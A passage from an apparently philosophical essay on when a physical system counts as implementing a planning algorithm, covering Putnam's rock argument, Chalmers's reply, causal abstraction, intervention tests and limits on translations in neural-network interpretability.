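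The philosopher Hilary Putnam later turned this into a detailed argument. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms and cools, and an observer can give them any labels. Suppose the observer labels the first state "considers left", the second "predicts 8", the third "considers right", the fourth "predicts 5" and the fifth "prefers left". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the steps of the planner at S.

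Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system must do more than pass through a matching sequence of states. Its steps must follow one another reliably, whereas a passing cloud could have sent the rock into a different state. The system must also match the steps the planner would have taken in other circumstances. The planner would have gone right if the exit had dropped to 1 point, but the labels don't specify what the rock would have done.

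These demands are weaker than they look. Chalmers showed that a system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can meet them for any simple machine without inputs. With the dial at 1, an observer labels the clock's states as the steps the planner takes when the exit is worth 8 points. With the dial at 2, the observer labels them as the steps the planner takes when the exit is worth 1 point. Although the clock only ticks, it now goes reliably through the right sequence in both cases.

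### Limits on assigning the roles

Chalmers's remedy is to describe the machine as several parts and require the physical system to have corresponding parts that affect one another in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes this remedy as its starting point. For planning, the part that predicts has to pass its forecast to the part that evaluates, and the evaluation has to reach whatever controls the action. The clock doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no separate forecast that someone could change while leaving the aim and the options alone. The bakery chain wouldn't meet it either if the analyst's report went unread, even if the forecast was excellent and the manager happened to choose the right site.

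This limit does not exclude the slime mould, because information clearly passes between its parts. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, describes its body as a mass of tiny contracting units that respond to local conditions and draw their neighbours into the same rhythm. In the maze, however, the slime mould has no forecast for these units to pass on.

A second limit is that the assignment must predict what happens when someone intervenes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly requires that computation in general involve mechanisms that make systematic differences to later states, not just a sequence that an observer can interpret afterwards. This excludes the rock and the bucket, as well as a company strategy that someone writes afterwards to make a series of accidents look deliberate, since changing the document would not have changed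 any of the decisions.

Intervention alone is still too weak a test if the observer may use any translation between the system and the roles. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm, even under interventions, given fairly weak assumptions. They also trained flexible translations for language models whose connections were still random. These models could not do the task, which was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as Mary in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". The interventions still had the predicted effect 100% of the time.

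A translation this powerful can itself do the computation that the observer attributes to the network. The same is true of the rock, because whoever labels its second state "predicts 8" must already know what the left turn yields. A third limit is therefore that the translation must not do the planning itself. One way to enforce this is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, which avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. But this assumes that networks store information in a linear form. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in another way, so a strict rule of this kind could exclude a real planner that encodes information unusually.

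Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements an algorithm even under a very contorted translation, but they deny that this always explains its behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child can tell whether two faces have the same expression because she understands sameness in general, she should also be able to tell whether two arrows point the same way, once she can distinguish up from down. Likewise, a researcher can assign the roles in a network using one set of mazes, then test the same assignment on others. The account of the Sokoban network passed such a test when researchers used it to help extend the network to a much larger board.

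Natural selection meets all three limits. Inheritance carries information from one generation to the next, and biologists can predict what will happen if they change which animals survive. So natural selection does not plan because no part of it forecasts what a variant would do before the variant exists, not because of careless labelling.

These limits don't always determine where a planner ends. If the bakery chain buys its forecasts from a consultancy, an observer can treat the consultancy as part of the planner or as a source of information for it. Under either description, a different forecast could lead to a different lease, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether planning took place.
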